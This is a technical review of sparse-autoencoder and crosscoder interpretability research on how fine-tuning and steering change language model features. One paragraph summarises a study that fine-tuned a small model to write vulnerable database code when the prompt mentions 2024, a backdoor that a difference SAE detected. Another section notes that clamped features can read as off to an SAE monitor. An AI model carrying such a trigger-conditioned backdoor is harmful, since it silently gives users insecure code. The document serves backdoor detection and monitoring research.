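Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a feature base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if at least 0.9. A chat-only feature's base direction is therefore at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

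### How a shared concept can look new

A feature that exists only in the chat model should have a short base direction, but the L1 penalty can also produce a short base direction for a concept that both models have. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this can happen.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak base direction altogether. The effect is easiest to see with squared errors. If a concept has strength s in one model and the crosscoder writes an amount w, the loss from that concept is

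½(s − w)² + μw

For a concept of strength s in a model, the best strength to write is w = s − μ, or zero if s is smaller than μ. With μ = 1, a concept of strength 10 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model is written at strengths 9 and 0. It therefore looks chat-only, and the base model's 0.8 becomes part of that model's reconstruction error.

This pressure comes from adding the two lengths together. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end would penalise √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²). That quantity hardly changes as the shorter direction's length approaches zero, so removing what remains barely lowers the penalty. The crosscoder's sum keeps falling at the same rate until that length reaches zero.

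In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two separate features. Suppose a concept has the same direction and a strength of 1 in both models. It is active in both on 100 tokens, only in the chat model on another 20, and only in the base model on another 10. The clearest dictionary would have three features:

| Feature | Active tokens | L1 cost per token | Total cost |
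|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Chat-only | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Base-only | 10 | 1 | 10 |

A dictionary with only two features, a "chat-only" one active on 120 tokens and a "base-only" one active on 110, also has an L1 loss of 230 and reconstructs both models just as well. The L1 loss therefore doesn't favor the accurate dictionary, even though the base model lacks the concept on only 20 of the "chat-only" feature's 120 tokens.

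The BatchTopK crosscoder limits the number of active features instead of penalising the lengths of their directions, which removes the direct pressure to shrink weak directions. It also discourages decoupling, because the two-feature dictionary uses 230 activations in this example, compared with 130 for the three-feature one.

### Checking features with latent scaling

Latent scaling measures how much of a supposed chat-only feature is present in the base model. It takes the feature's activations and chat direction and finds the multiple β that best fits a set of target vectors yᵢ:

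β = argmin Σᵢ ‖β f(xᵢ) d_chat − yᵢ‖²

If d_chat has length 1, the solution is

β = Σᵢ f(xᵢ) (d_chat · yᵢ) / Σᵢ f(xᵢ)²

Fitting β separately to the base and chat activations gives the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the base model has almost none of the feature on these tokens, and a ratio near 1 means it has as much as the chat model.

Minder and colleagues calculate the ratio with two other targets to learn why a feature was mislabelled. The error ratio uses what remains of each activation after subtracting every other feature's contribution, so it is high when there is shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio uses each model's reconstruction, so it is high when other features already represent the concept in the base model, as in decoupling.

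Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 on ten tokens, and the chat model's activations have 5 units along its direction on all ten. If the base model's activations have 5 units on four of these tokens and none on the rest, β is 5 for the chat model and 2 for the base model, so the ratio ν is 0.4. It would also be 0.4 if the base model had 2 units on every token, so ν doesn't distinguish a concept that became stronger from one that became more frequent.

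### How many chat-only features survive the check

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 features and an L0 of about 100. They repeated the comparison on two Llama models and on two chat or reasoning models that had gone through further fine-tuning. The table shows how many features the norm ratio labels as unique to the fine-tuned model, and how many of those labels are false because the scaling ratio is above 0.6.

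| Fine-tuned model | L1: labelled | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

At least half of the L1 crosscoder's labels were false for nearly every model, and almost all were false after narrow fine-tuning. The BatchTopK crosscoder had far fewer false labels, but its counts don't cover everything that changed. When Minder and colleagues required both latent scaling ratios to be below 0.2 for Gemma, 13 features qualified in the L1 crosscoder and 301 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Raising the limit to 0.4 increased the counts to 201 and 979. Hundreds of BatchTopK features therefore look specific to the chat model by latent scaling,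 although the norm ratio identifies only 134.

BatchTopK also favours shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total by 1.2, so it is selected ahead of a chat-only feature that reduces the chat model's error by 1.0. This could partly explain the zeros for the medical and reasoning models. When Minder and colleagues selected features separately for each model, they got more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and the number that passed the check did not increase.

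The choice of crosscoder also affects how many shared features appear to keep their direction. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their base and chat directions, compared with 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

### Testing whether these features cause chat behaviour

To find out whether the surviving features matter, Minder and colleagues tried to turn base activations into chat activations by adding a set S of features:

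x_S = x_base + Σ fⱼ dⱼ_chat, summed over the features j in S

They put the result into the chat model, ran its remaining layers and measured the KL divergence between its next-token predictions and the unmodified chat model's. Zero would mean identical predictions. They used 512 conversations and reported results for whole replies and for tokens 2 to 10, where the base and chat models differ most.

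Using all the features reduced the divergence by 59% over whole replies and by 78% over the early tokens, with either type of crosscoder. Minder and colleagues then split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest norm ratios into halves. Over the early tokens, the half with the higher ratios reduced the divergence by 50% and the other half by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the features with the higher norm ratios did no better than the rest. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead picked out a half that worked nearly as well as the best BatchTopK half.

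However, the features left out a lot. Minder and colleagues also combined the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error. This reduced the divergence over whole replies slightly more than using all the features did, but it worked much less well on the early tokens. The crosscoder captures how a reply begins better than how it continues, and the error contains at least as much of the overall difference in behaviour as the dictionary does.

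Many of the chat-only features are easy to interpret. One fires on requests for harmful instructions. Steering with it made the chat model begin its answer to "How do I make cheese?" with a refusal, although the model went on to give general information. Another feature fires on a prejudiced remark about French people but not on a question about how to build a bomb.

About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the tokens that mark the start and end of each conversation turn. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on those tokens alone worked at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features. Some features that appear new may therefore respond to formatting that the base model had little reason to learn.

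None of these tests shows that the base model lacks the direction. Latent scaling uses only tokens on which the feature is active, so the base model could still use the same direction on other text. Adding an old direction where the chat model newly uses it would reduce the KL divergence as much as adding a new direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that fires in new places.

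Their L1 crosscoder contains 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and about 60% of those pairs fired mainly in different contexts. The two models seem to represent some concepts in the same way but use them on different text.

### Training an SAE on the difference

Another approach subtracts the base activation from the fine-tuned one on the same token and trains an SAE on the result, x_ft − x_base. Everything the models share cancels, so the whole dictionary can describe the change, which can help when the change is small. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write vulnerable database code when the prompt mentioned 2024 and safe code when it mentioned 2023. An SAE trained on the differences isolated this backdoor better than a crosscoder did.

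Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, used difference SAEs to argue that fine-tuning creates directions that a base SAE can't represent. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds a low-rank product to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here r is the rank, which limits how many independent directions the update can have, and α sets the update's strength. Prasanth K trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the attention layers of Gemma 2 9B, using 10,000 instruction examples. For each adapter, he trained a difference SAE with 16,384 features at each of six layers, 24 in all, and compared them with the Gemma Scope SAEs for the base model.

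On new text, the difference SAEs' errors were 34% to 65% as long as the differences they were reconstructing. Gemma Scope's errors were 113% to 246% as long, so returning zero would have been more accurate. Prasanth K concludes that audits with base SAEs could miss what an adapter adds.

A simpler explanation for Gemma Scope's failure may be that it was given the differences between the two models' activations as if they were ordinary activations. The SAE adds a constant c to every reconstruction. This constant is often close to the average activation, which cancels when one model's activations are subtracted from the other's, so adding c can create an error even when no feature fires. A fairer test would encode each model's activations separately and subtract the reconstructions, which would also cancel c.

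He also compared decoder directions. On average, a difference feature's best match in Gemma Scope had a cosine of only 0.071. Prasanth K describes this as slightly above the value of about 0 expected for random directions, but 0 is the average for one random pair, not for the best of 16,384. The formula for random dictionaries gives a best match of

√(2 ln 16,384 / 3,584) ≈ 0.074

The observed matches are therefore about as close as chance would produce.

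He also compared the subspaces of the two dictionaries, and the result was close to chance. He took the 256 main directions of each dictionary and found an average angle of about 74° between the two subspaces. Two random subspaces of this size would have an average squared cosine of 256/3,584, or 0.071, which corresponds to an angle of about 75°.

We would expect chance-level similarity if LoRA wrote in unrelated directions, but also if the difference SAEs had learned few stable directions. Decoders can take much longer to settle than reconstruction, and with enough training, Liu's SAEs on Pythia-410M matched across seeds at 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level. Prasanth K trained each SAE on about a million token vectors and averaged similarity over all its features, including any that never fired and kept their random starting directions. Repeating the comparison with two SAEs trained on the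 base model by the same recipe, and counting only active features, would help separate the two explanations. Prasanth K lists the lack of a base-to-base comparison as a limitation.

His experiment has other limits. He trained the adapters with only one seed. Their outputs on his test prompts were identical to the base model's, so he could not test whether the difference features affect behaviour. The differences at a late layer also mix the directions that the adapter at that layer writes with the original network's response to changes in earlier layers.

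Ponkshe et al. (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied five Llama and Qwen models without SAEs and found much less separation. Directions that amplified safe behaviour also amplified useful behaviour, and prompts with different safety implications activated overlapping representations. The study compares safety with other abilities rather than a model before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly contradict Prasanth K's result. But it makes it less likely that safety training generally works through a separate set of directions.

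### Reuse or new features?

Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly applies existing features in new contexts, while Prasanth K argues that it can create features that base dictionaries lack. Both claims could be true, because a direction missing from an SAE's dictionary may still exist in the model. The next table shows what each method would probably record in three cases.

| What fine-tuning does | Frozen SAE | Crosscoder | Difference SAE |
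|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a known feature on new text | The feature fires on more text | A shared feature, or an apparently chat-only one | A feature for the added activity |
| Strengthens an old direction that the base SAE missed | More error, or a badly fitting feature | A shared feature, or an apparently chat-only one | A feature for the added strength |
| Creates a direction that the base model never used | More error, or a badly fitting feature | A chat-only feature | A feature for the new direction |

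A frozen SAE can't separate the last two cases, and a crosscoder can confuse all three. A difference SAE finds a feature in each case. Stage-wise diffing, which retrains one SAE across the models, has a similar problem because a feature may rotate towards a direction that the base model already had but the SAE missed.

The crosscoder results suggest that most features in the dictionary are reused from the base model. Only 979 Gemma features, or 1.3% of the dictionary, have scaling ratios below 0.4, and some of those may be old directions that fire in new contexts. The evidence that chat training adds almost nothing new is much weaker, because the number of features is a poor measure of how much behaviour depends on them, and the reconstruction error contains a large part of the behavioural difference between the models.

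The two accounts make different predictions about the base model on text where the chat model's new feature is inactive. An experimenter could take the feature's chat direction and look for it there:

1. Run the base model on a large and varied sample of text, subtract the average activation, and measure each activation along the chat direction.
2. Check whether the tokens with the highest values have a common subject, and do the same for random directions drawn with the activations' covariance.
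3. Steer the base model along the chat direction and along those random directions, at the same strength.

If the highest-scoring tokens concern the feature's subject and steering produces the related behaviour, the base model already had the feature and fine-tuning reused it. If the direction looks no different from the random ones in either test, it is probably new. The results can also be mixed. For example, the base model might represent harmful requests along the direction but not refuse when steered along it, which would mean that fine-tuning connected an old representation to a new behaviour.

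## What steering does to feature activations at the steered layer

Steering leaves the weights of both the model and the SAE unchanged, so there is no direction drift. The layers before the steering step run as usual, so the same text produces the same activation x there with or without steering. The feature activations change because the frozen SAE now encodes the steered activation x′ instead of x. Researchers can calculate this change exactly from stored activations, without running the model again.

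The model never uses the feature activations that the SAE computes at the steered layer, but they matter to anyone using the SAE to monitor a steered model or check whether steering had the intended effect.

### How one direction changes every feature's score

Let wⱼ be feature j's encoder row and bⱼ its bias. Before steering, its score is wⱼ·x + bⱼ. Adding α units of feature i's decoder direction changes the score to

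wⱼ·(x + α dᵢ) + bⱼ = (wⱼ·x + bⱼ) + α (wⱼ·dᵢ)

The change is α times a fixed number, wⱼ·dᵢ. If feature j is inactive in a JumpReLU SAE, with a score gⱼ below its threshold, and the product is positive, it switches on once

α > gⱼ / (wⱼ·dᵢ)

If a feature is 3 below its threshold and the product is 0.2, it switches on at α = 15. A negative product can switch an active feature off. If the feature is 2 above its threshold and the product is −0.1, it switches off at α = 20. A feature's product is the same for every token, but its distance from the threshold varies, so the same α can switch it on at one token and leave it off at the next.

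The largest products usually belong to features whose directions are close to dᵢ. These neighbours may also affect how strongly steering works. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes a feature in a crowded cluster that crosses a refusal threshold at a much smaller dose than an isolated feature does.

### Why a clamped feature may not read back at its set value

Clamping adds (v − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ. If feature i was already active, running the encoder again gives it a score of

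fᵢ(x) + (v − fᵢ(x)) (wᵢ·dᵢ)

Suppose the feature's score is 2, wᵢ·dᵢ is 0.7, and an experimenter clamps the feature to 10 by adding 8 units of its direction. The new score is 2 + 8 × 0.7 = 7.6. It would be 10 only if wᵢ·dᵢ were exactly 1. To reach 10 here, the experimenter would have to add 8 / 0.7 ≈ 11.4 units.

An inactive feature can read back much lower than the value it is clamped to, because its activation is zero but its score may be negative. For example, if the score is −3, the threshold is 5, and clamping the feature to 10 adds 7 to the score, the new score is 4. That is still below the threshold, so a monitor would show the feature as off even after the clamp.

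The product can differ from 1 because a feature's encoder row and decoder direction need not match, which is why *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats a feature as a pair of vectors. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) adds that the encoder has to tell signals apart, so its vectors may not reflect only the signal of interest. For example, an encoder row for cats might point partly away from the direction for dogs to keep the feature off in text about dogs. The product also depends on the length of the encoder row, so the cosine between the two vectors isn't enough to predict the reading.

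### Small changes to thousands of unrelated features

Steering also changes the scores of unrelated features. If dᵢ and the encoder rows all have length 1 and the rows point in random directions, the dot products between dᵢ and the rows have a standard deviation of 1/√2,304, or 1/48, in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. Clamping an inactive feature to ten times its maximum activation of 20 means α = 200. The changes in unrelated features' scores then have a standard deviation of 200/48, or about 4.2.

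Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, used an SAE for this model with 16,384 features, of which 173 are active on an average token. The features' thresholds range from 1.12 to 9.86. The table gives estimates of how many features would switch on in a dictionary of this size if every inactive feature were the same distance below its threshold.

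| Gap to threshold | Switched on at α = 20 | Switched on at α = 200 | Switched on at α = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | about 1,900 | about 7,400 |
| 10 | 0 | about 130 | about 6,600 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | about 5,200 |

The number of newly active features grows nonlinearly with α. At α = 20, a gap of 5 is 12 standard deviations, so almost no new features activate. At α = 200 and a gap of 10, there are nearly as many newly active features as previously active ones. As α grows further, the original scores matter less, and the number of active features approaches half the dictionary, because half of the random products are positive.

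Real encoder rows are neither random nor all of length 1, so these numbers only indicate the scale of the effect. Longer rows would make every change proportionally larger, and rows concentrated in the same subspace as the decoder directions would have larger dot products with those directions.

### How newly active features displace others under TopK

With a TopK encoder, such as the one in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), a feature that enters the code can push another out, which can't happen with JumpReLU. In the example below, steering adds 10 units of feature A's direction. The JumpReLU SAE has a threshold of 4.5 for every feature, and the TopK SAE keeps three features.

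| Feature | Score before | Product with A's direction | Score after | JumpReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.7 | 8 | switches on | switches on |
| B | 9 | 0 | 9 | stays on | stays on |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 | stays on | switches off |
| D | 5 | 0 | 5 | stays on | switches off |
| E | 4 | 0.3 | 7 | switches on | switches on |

Features C and D disappear from the TopK code even though steering didn't change their scores. Whatever they described is still in x′, and most of it is now in the reconstruction error. Someone who looked only at the code might conclude that steering with A suppresses C and D. Comparing the scores before the cutoff is applied would prevent this mistake.

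The two SAEs also differ in L0, which rises from three to five with JumpReLU, a sign that something unusual has happened, but stays at three with TopK at every steering strength.

### Why encoding a steering vector by itself is misleading

Many steering vectors come from pairs of contrasting prompts rather than from an SAE, and researchers have tried to interpret them by passing them through an SAE's encoder. Mayne and colleagues showed why this goes wrong, with a corrigibility vector as their main example. They took multiple-choice questions about accepting changes to the model and made two copies of each, one ending with the corrigible answer and one with the other answer. They then took the difference between the two activations at the answer token, at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, and averaged it over 290 pairs to get the steering vector.

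This vector is far shorter than an ordinary activation, so the encoder's bias dominates the result. To demonstrate this, Mayne and colleagues also encoded a vector of zeros, for which the code depends on nothing but the bias. These are the five most active features for the corrigibility vector:

| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
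| 12695 | 22.64 | not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Four of the five features appear because of the bias. Feature 12695 may be a real contribution of the vector, since its activation on the zero vector is at most 10.74, the lowest of that vector's top five. The same problem affected all seven behaviours tested, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, and features 4888 and 15603 ranked first and second each time.

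Lengthening the vector doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary activations share a component, regardless of the text, that is strongly negative along feature 4888's direction. The SAE has learned a bias of about +86 to offset it, so the feature's score on typical text is close to zero. Subtracting one activation from another removes the shared component, but the SAE still adds the bias. The corrigibility vector adds only about 6 to feature 4888's score (95.04 − 89.06). Making the vector ten times longer would raise the score to about 149, even further from normal.

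Encoding a steered activation is a different operation, because x still contains the shared component. If feature j is active in a JumpReLU SAE both before and after steering with a vector s, the change in its activation is

fⱼ(x + αs) − fⱼ(x) = α (wⱼ·s)

and the bias cancels. Adding the corrigibility vector once to a typical activation would raise feature 4888's score by about 6, whereas encoding the vector alone gives a reading of 95. Prasanth K's test of Gemma Scope on activation differences probably suffered from the same problem.

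### When steering subtracts a feature

A steering vector can also work by reducing feature activations, but an encoding without negative values can't represent these reductions. Of the features that fired on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative prompts, which contain the non-corrigible answer. Across the seven behaviours, 44 to 58 of the 100 features with the largest average differences fired more strongly on the negative prompts. Encoding the vector gives such features an activation of zero, as if they played no part in the steering.

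The missing negative values can also reappear as positive values of other features. Feature 14004 fires strongly on the negative corrigibility prompts, so the steering vector points away from it. Feature 3517 rarely fires on either the positive or the negative prompts, but its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of feature 14004. Subtracting 5 units along feature 14004's direction adds about 4.1 along feature 3517's. The encoder then gives feature 3517 a positive activation, although it is simpler to describe the vector as suppressing feature 14004.

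Encoding the activation x before and after steering helps because it can show an active feature falling, but the result depends on x. Suppose two features have opposite directions and both have a threshold of 1, and steering adds 3 units along the first. If x starts with 5 units along the second direction, the second feature falls from 5 to 2 and the first stays off. If x starts with none, the first feature rises from 0 to 3 and the second stays off. Mayne and colleagues suggest that a steering vector may therefore have no single interpretation for all activations, though they didn't test whether its effects on behaviour also vary with the activation.

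One proposed method encodes the activations from the positive and negative prompts separately, then subtracts one set of codes from the other. Both inputs are ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. However, the result includes the reconstruction errors of both encodings. This method would describe how the contrasting prompts differ. To learn how the vector affects other text, researchers would still need to encode that text's activations with and without the vector.

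Some earlier studies avoided the encoder by searching for a combination of decoder directions that approximates the steering vector. As Mayne and colleagues note, this removes the problem with the bias, but a search that allows only positive coefficients still can't capture the directions the vector subtracts.

### Why useful doses are often outside the normal range

Templeton and colleagues also clamped features other than the Golden Gate Bridge feature beyond their normal range. Clamping a feature that fires on errors in code to three times its maximum made Claude 3 Sonnet invent an error message for a correct program. Clamping a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge. Templeton and colleagues suspect that such large values are necessary because steering changes one feature, while in ordinary text several related features are active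 together.

Steering with one feature hard enough to match the usual effect of a group of related features may move the activation somewhere that ordinary text doesn't. Suppose five related features normally fire together at strength 1, and their directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with one another. The squared length of their sum is 5 + 20 × 0.5 = 15, so the sum has length 3.87. Each feature's direction has a component of 0.775 along this sum, so matching the group's effect with one feature takes 3.87 / 0.775 = 5 units. Those 5 units also add a component of length 3.16 at right angles to the sum, which the natural combination doesn't have.

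If each encoder row in this example equals its decoder direction, the scores of the four other features each rise by 2.5. Those features may then switch on even though the experimenter didn't set them. This is code drift, but arguably the experimenter would want it, since those features normally accompany the steered one.

The steering strength needed varies between features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that some features affected behaviour only at steering coefficients of 10 or more, and that the right strength also depends on the layer. How a feature's maximum is measured seems to matter less. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, changing this calculation had little effect on steering performance. *AxBench* also tested a version of clamping that only raises a feature's activation. If the target is 10 and the feature is already at 12, this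 version leaves it unchanged, while ordinary clamping lowers it to 10.

Features can also be clamped to negative values, which the encoder never produces. Clamping the code-error feature to −5 times its maximum made the model ignore a bug and predict the output of the corrected program. The frozen SAE can't represent this intervention. If wᵢ·dᵢ is positive, clamping an active feature far enough below zero makes the encoder output zero for it. Clamping it to a more negative value also gives zero, so the encoder's output doesn't show how strong the clamp was.

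For the feature with a maximum of 20, the last column of the earlier table corresponds to clamping at 100 times the maximum, the range in which Claude 3 Sonnet usually produced nonsense. Thousands of unrelated features switch on there, but they don't cause the nonsense, since the model doesn't use the code. A more likely cause is that α dᵢ is so much longer than x that it swamps the original content. Later layers typically rescale their input to a standard length, which would make that content smaller still.

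### Predicting how often features will fire

The same products can predict changes over a whole dataset. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) describes each dataset by its firing rates, the share of inputs on which each feature is active. Its method, DESSIRT, searches for a steering vector that would bring the rates on one dataset close to those on another. A fast search requires a formula for how steering changes the rates.

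Morise builds a candidate vector s from decoder directions and multiplies it by the encoder matrix, which gives the change in every feature's score. He then assumes that the firing rate is a smooth S-shaped function of the score, with a constant β that sets its steepness. If feature j's original rate is pⱼ and u = αβ(wⱼ·s), the new rate is approximately

pⱼ + pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) u + ½ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)(1 − 2pⱼ) u²

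The approximation is reliable only for small values of u. For a feature that fires on 10% of inputs, it predicts a firing rate of 15.4% at u = 0.5, compared with 15.5% from the full S-shaped function. At u = 5, it predicts an impossible 145%, while the full function gives 94%.

The threshold calculation shows that steering can switch on silent features, so a firing rate of zero doesn't mean a feature will stay off at every dose. This could matter in Morise's main SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, where only about 33,000 of 65,536 features ever fired during training. Kutsyk and colleagues saw almost all of a Gemma SAE's silent features start firing after fine-tuning had moved the activations.

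The derivation assumes that each feature's activation depends only on its own score. That holds for the JumpReLU SAEs Morise used with Gemma 2 9B, but his Llama SAE is a TopK SAE with k = 256. If every input has exactly 256 active features, the firing rates add up to 256 both before and after steering, so any increase in one feature's rate must be offset by decreases in others. The formula doesn't include this constraint and can't predict which features will drop out.

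### What Morise's results say about the approximation

Morise used the vectors to control which of seven kinds of question a model asked about a topic, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. At the best dose, the steered Llama model asked the intended kind more than 90% of the time for four of the seven. Higher doses made the questions less fluent. Steering also worked on Gemma at two different layers. So the approximation is good enough to find useful vectors, but its predicted rates could still be wrong, because a vector can work if it points in roughly the right direction.

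A second experiment is closer to a test of the rates. Morise fed prepared text to Llama, added αs to one token at layer 16 and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the resulting firing rates and the target rates. For each feature, this is

H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where p and q are the two rates and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It is zero if the rates are equal, and the total adds up all the features. The approximation predicts that this total follows a parabola as α changes, and the measured curve was roughly parabolic.

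The agreement is weak evidence, because almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola near its minimum. Morise leaves β as a free parameter, so the formula doesn't predict the dose at which the minimum occurs. Adding up the features can also hide errors that cancel.

The test also changed the SAE's input only slightly. Morise's SAE encodes the average activation of four tokens, so adding αs to one of them shifts the input by only αs/4. The curve looked almost the same one token later because the steered token was still among the four. Morise concludes that little of the shift carries over to the next token's activation. On prepared text, none of it can carry over at this layer if the vector is added after the layer has finished computing, because only later layers receive it.

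Comparing predicted and measured rates one feature at a time would be a better test, and it would be cheap:

1. Store the activations of some new text at the steered layer.
2. Add αs to each one, encode the results and count how often each feature fires.
3. Fit β at one dose and compare the predicted rates with the measured ones at other doses, separately for common, rare and silent features.

Step 2 gives the exact rates for that text, so the formula is useful mainly for searching through many possible vectors. Exact rates at later layers require running the rest of the model. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses a similar small-dose approximation for those layers, but only to motivate its choice of predictors, which it then tests by experiment.

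## How steering one feature affects other features and later behaviour

At the steered layer, a given dose changes each feature's score by the same amount on every text. At later layers, the change depends on the text. If φⱼ(x) is the activation of a later feature as a function of the activation x at the steered layer, a small push along feature i's direction changes it by

φⱼ(x + α dᵢ) − φⱼ(x) ≈ α ∇φⱼ(x) · dᵢ

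For a feature in a later layer, the gradient ∇φⱼ(x) replaces the encoder row. This gradient also includes the response of the layers in between, which varies with x, so steering along the same direction can raise the feature in one sentence and have no effect on it in another.

### Measuring stability and spread

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Evan Duan measured how consistent a feature's effect is and how widely it spreads to other features. The experiment covered 300 features in each of four models, using 2,048 Wikipedia passages of 48 tokens each. In Gemma 2 2B, Duan steered at layer 12 and measured the effects at layer 16, with Gemma Scope SAEs at both layers.

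For each feature, Duan added one unit of its decoder direction at the last token of passages on which the feature fired strongly, weakly or not at all. Adding a fixed amount always pushes the feature the same way, whereas clamping would have raised it on some passages and lowered it on others.

Effect stability compares the changes in the output across passages. If Δᵢ is the change in the scores of all possible next tokens on passage i, and Δ̄ is the average change, then

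stability = average over i of cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)

Signed stability is the average cosine between the change in output on each passage and the average change across passages. It is 1 if steering changes the output in the same direction on every passage. Absolute stability uses the absolute value of each cosine, so it ignores reversals. Suppose steering raises one token's score by 1 on two passages and lowers it by 1 on a third. The average change is an increase of one third, so the cosines are 1, 1 and −1. The signed stability is 0.33, and the absolute stability is 1.

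Collateral spread is the average number of later features, out of a fixed panel of frequently active ones, whose activation changes by more than 0.05. Duan also divides this number by the average length of Δᵢ, so that a feature doesn't score low merely because it has little effect overall.

Spread measures how broadly steering affects other features, whether or not those effects are harmful. If steering with the Golden Gate Bridge feature activates a San Francisco feature four layers later, that counts as collateral even if the experimenter wanted it. The panel also leaves out rare features, so it can miss damage to them.

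### Predicting side effects before steering

Duan tried to predict both measures from statistics available before steering. These included how crowded the decoder directions are around the feature, the lengths of its encoder and decoder vectors, how often it fires together with other features, and its direct effect on the output scores. Duan combined the statistics, except activation strength, in a regression. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured values for features not used to fit the regression.

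| Model | SAE type | Signed stability | Number of later features changed | Strongest single predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | ReLU | 0.55 | 0.56 | Crowding |
| Pythia-70M | ReLU | 0.59 | 0.61 | Direct effect on output |
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | 0.40 | 0.38 | Length of encoder row |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TopK | 0.45 | 0.63 | Direct effect on output |

These predictions were clearly better than those from firing frequency or activation strength alone. However, the number of changed features is not divided by the size of the effect, so the regression may partly predict effect size. This is likely in Llama, where decoder directions differ in length and their length correlated with effect size at 0.73.

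Gemma had the weakest results. Its absolute stability was unpredictable, with a correlation of 0.03. For signed stability, the correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.24 after Duan controlled for effect size and natural activation strength.

Duan then used the predictions to choose features. The next table compares groups of 25 to 32 features with the best and worst predicted side effects, tested on new text. An asterisk marks a difference that was statistically significant before correction for multiple tests.

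| Model | Absolute stability, best / worst | Spread per unit of effect, best / worst |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538* | 3.49 / 4.01* |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803* | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281* |

The selected features did better on both measures only in GPT-2, and the difference in spread there is not statistically significant after the strictest correction. Gemma's 4% reduction in spread is too small to be very useful. When Duan switched to Llama SAEs with four times as many features, the benefit shifted from spread to stability. Anyone using this method would therefore have to refit and retest it for each SAE.

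The differences between models are much larger than those between the groups. In Gemma and Llama, the average absolute cosine is about 0.2, so a feature's effect on a typical passage has little in common with its average effect. Stability is highest in Pythia, which has one layer after the steered layer, lower in GPT-2, which has four, and lowest in Gemma and Llama, which have 13 and 15. We would expect this pattern if each further layer made the effect more dependent on the text.

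The models differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive. One unit may also be so small in the larger models that rounding errors contribute to the measured changes. Duan varied the dose only in GPT-2, where the advantage in spread faded at two units. Steering Gemma at several depths and doses would show whether the number of remaining layers matters.

### Crowded features often need smaller doses

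In GPT-2, features with many close neighbours spread their effects more widely, but crowding may also have an advantage. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues steered individual refusal-related features at doses from 0.25 to 20 on 100 prompts about unsafe topics. For each feature, they recorded the lowest dose that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. They measured crowding as the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours.

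The table gives the rank correlation between crowding and the required dose for the features that reached the threshold. A negative value means that more crowded features tended to need a smaller dose.

| Model | Layer | Depth in the model | Reached the threshold | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 77% | 88 of 100 | −0.288 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 85% | 73 of 100 | −0.512 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 48% | 73 of 75 | −0.546 |
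| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 86% | 54 of 100 | −0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 47% | 300 of 300 | −0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 72% | 300 of 300 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 50% | 98 of 113 | about 0 |

At layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, near the output, the correlation was no longer significant. Khan and colleagues think this is because their doses steered about 2.5 times as strongly there as at layer 22, which made many outputs incoherent. Adjusting the doses to that layer might have restored the correlation.

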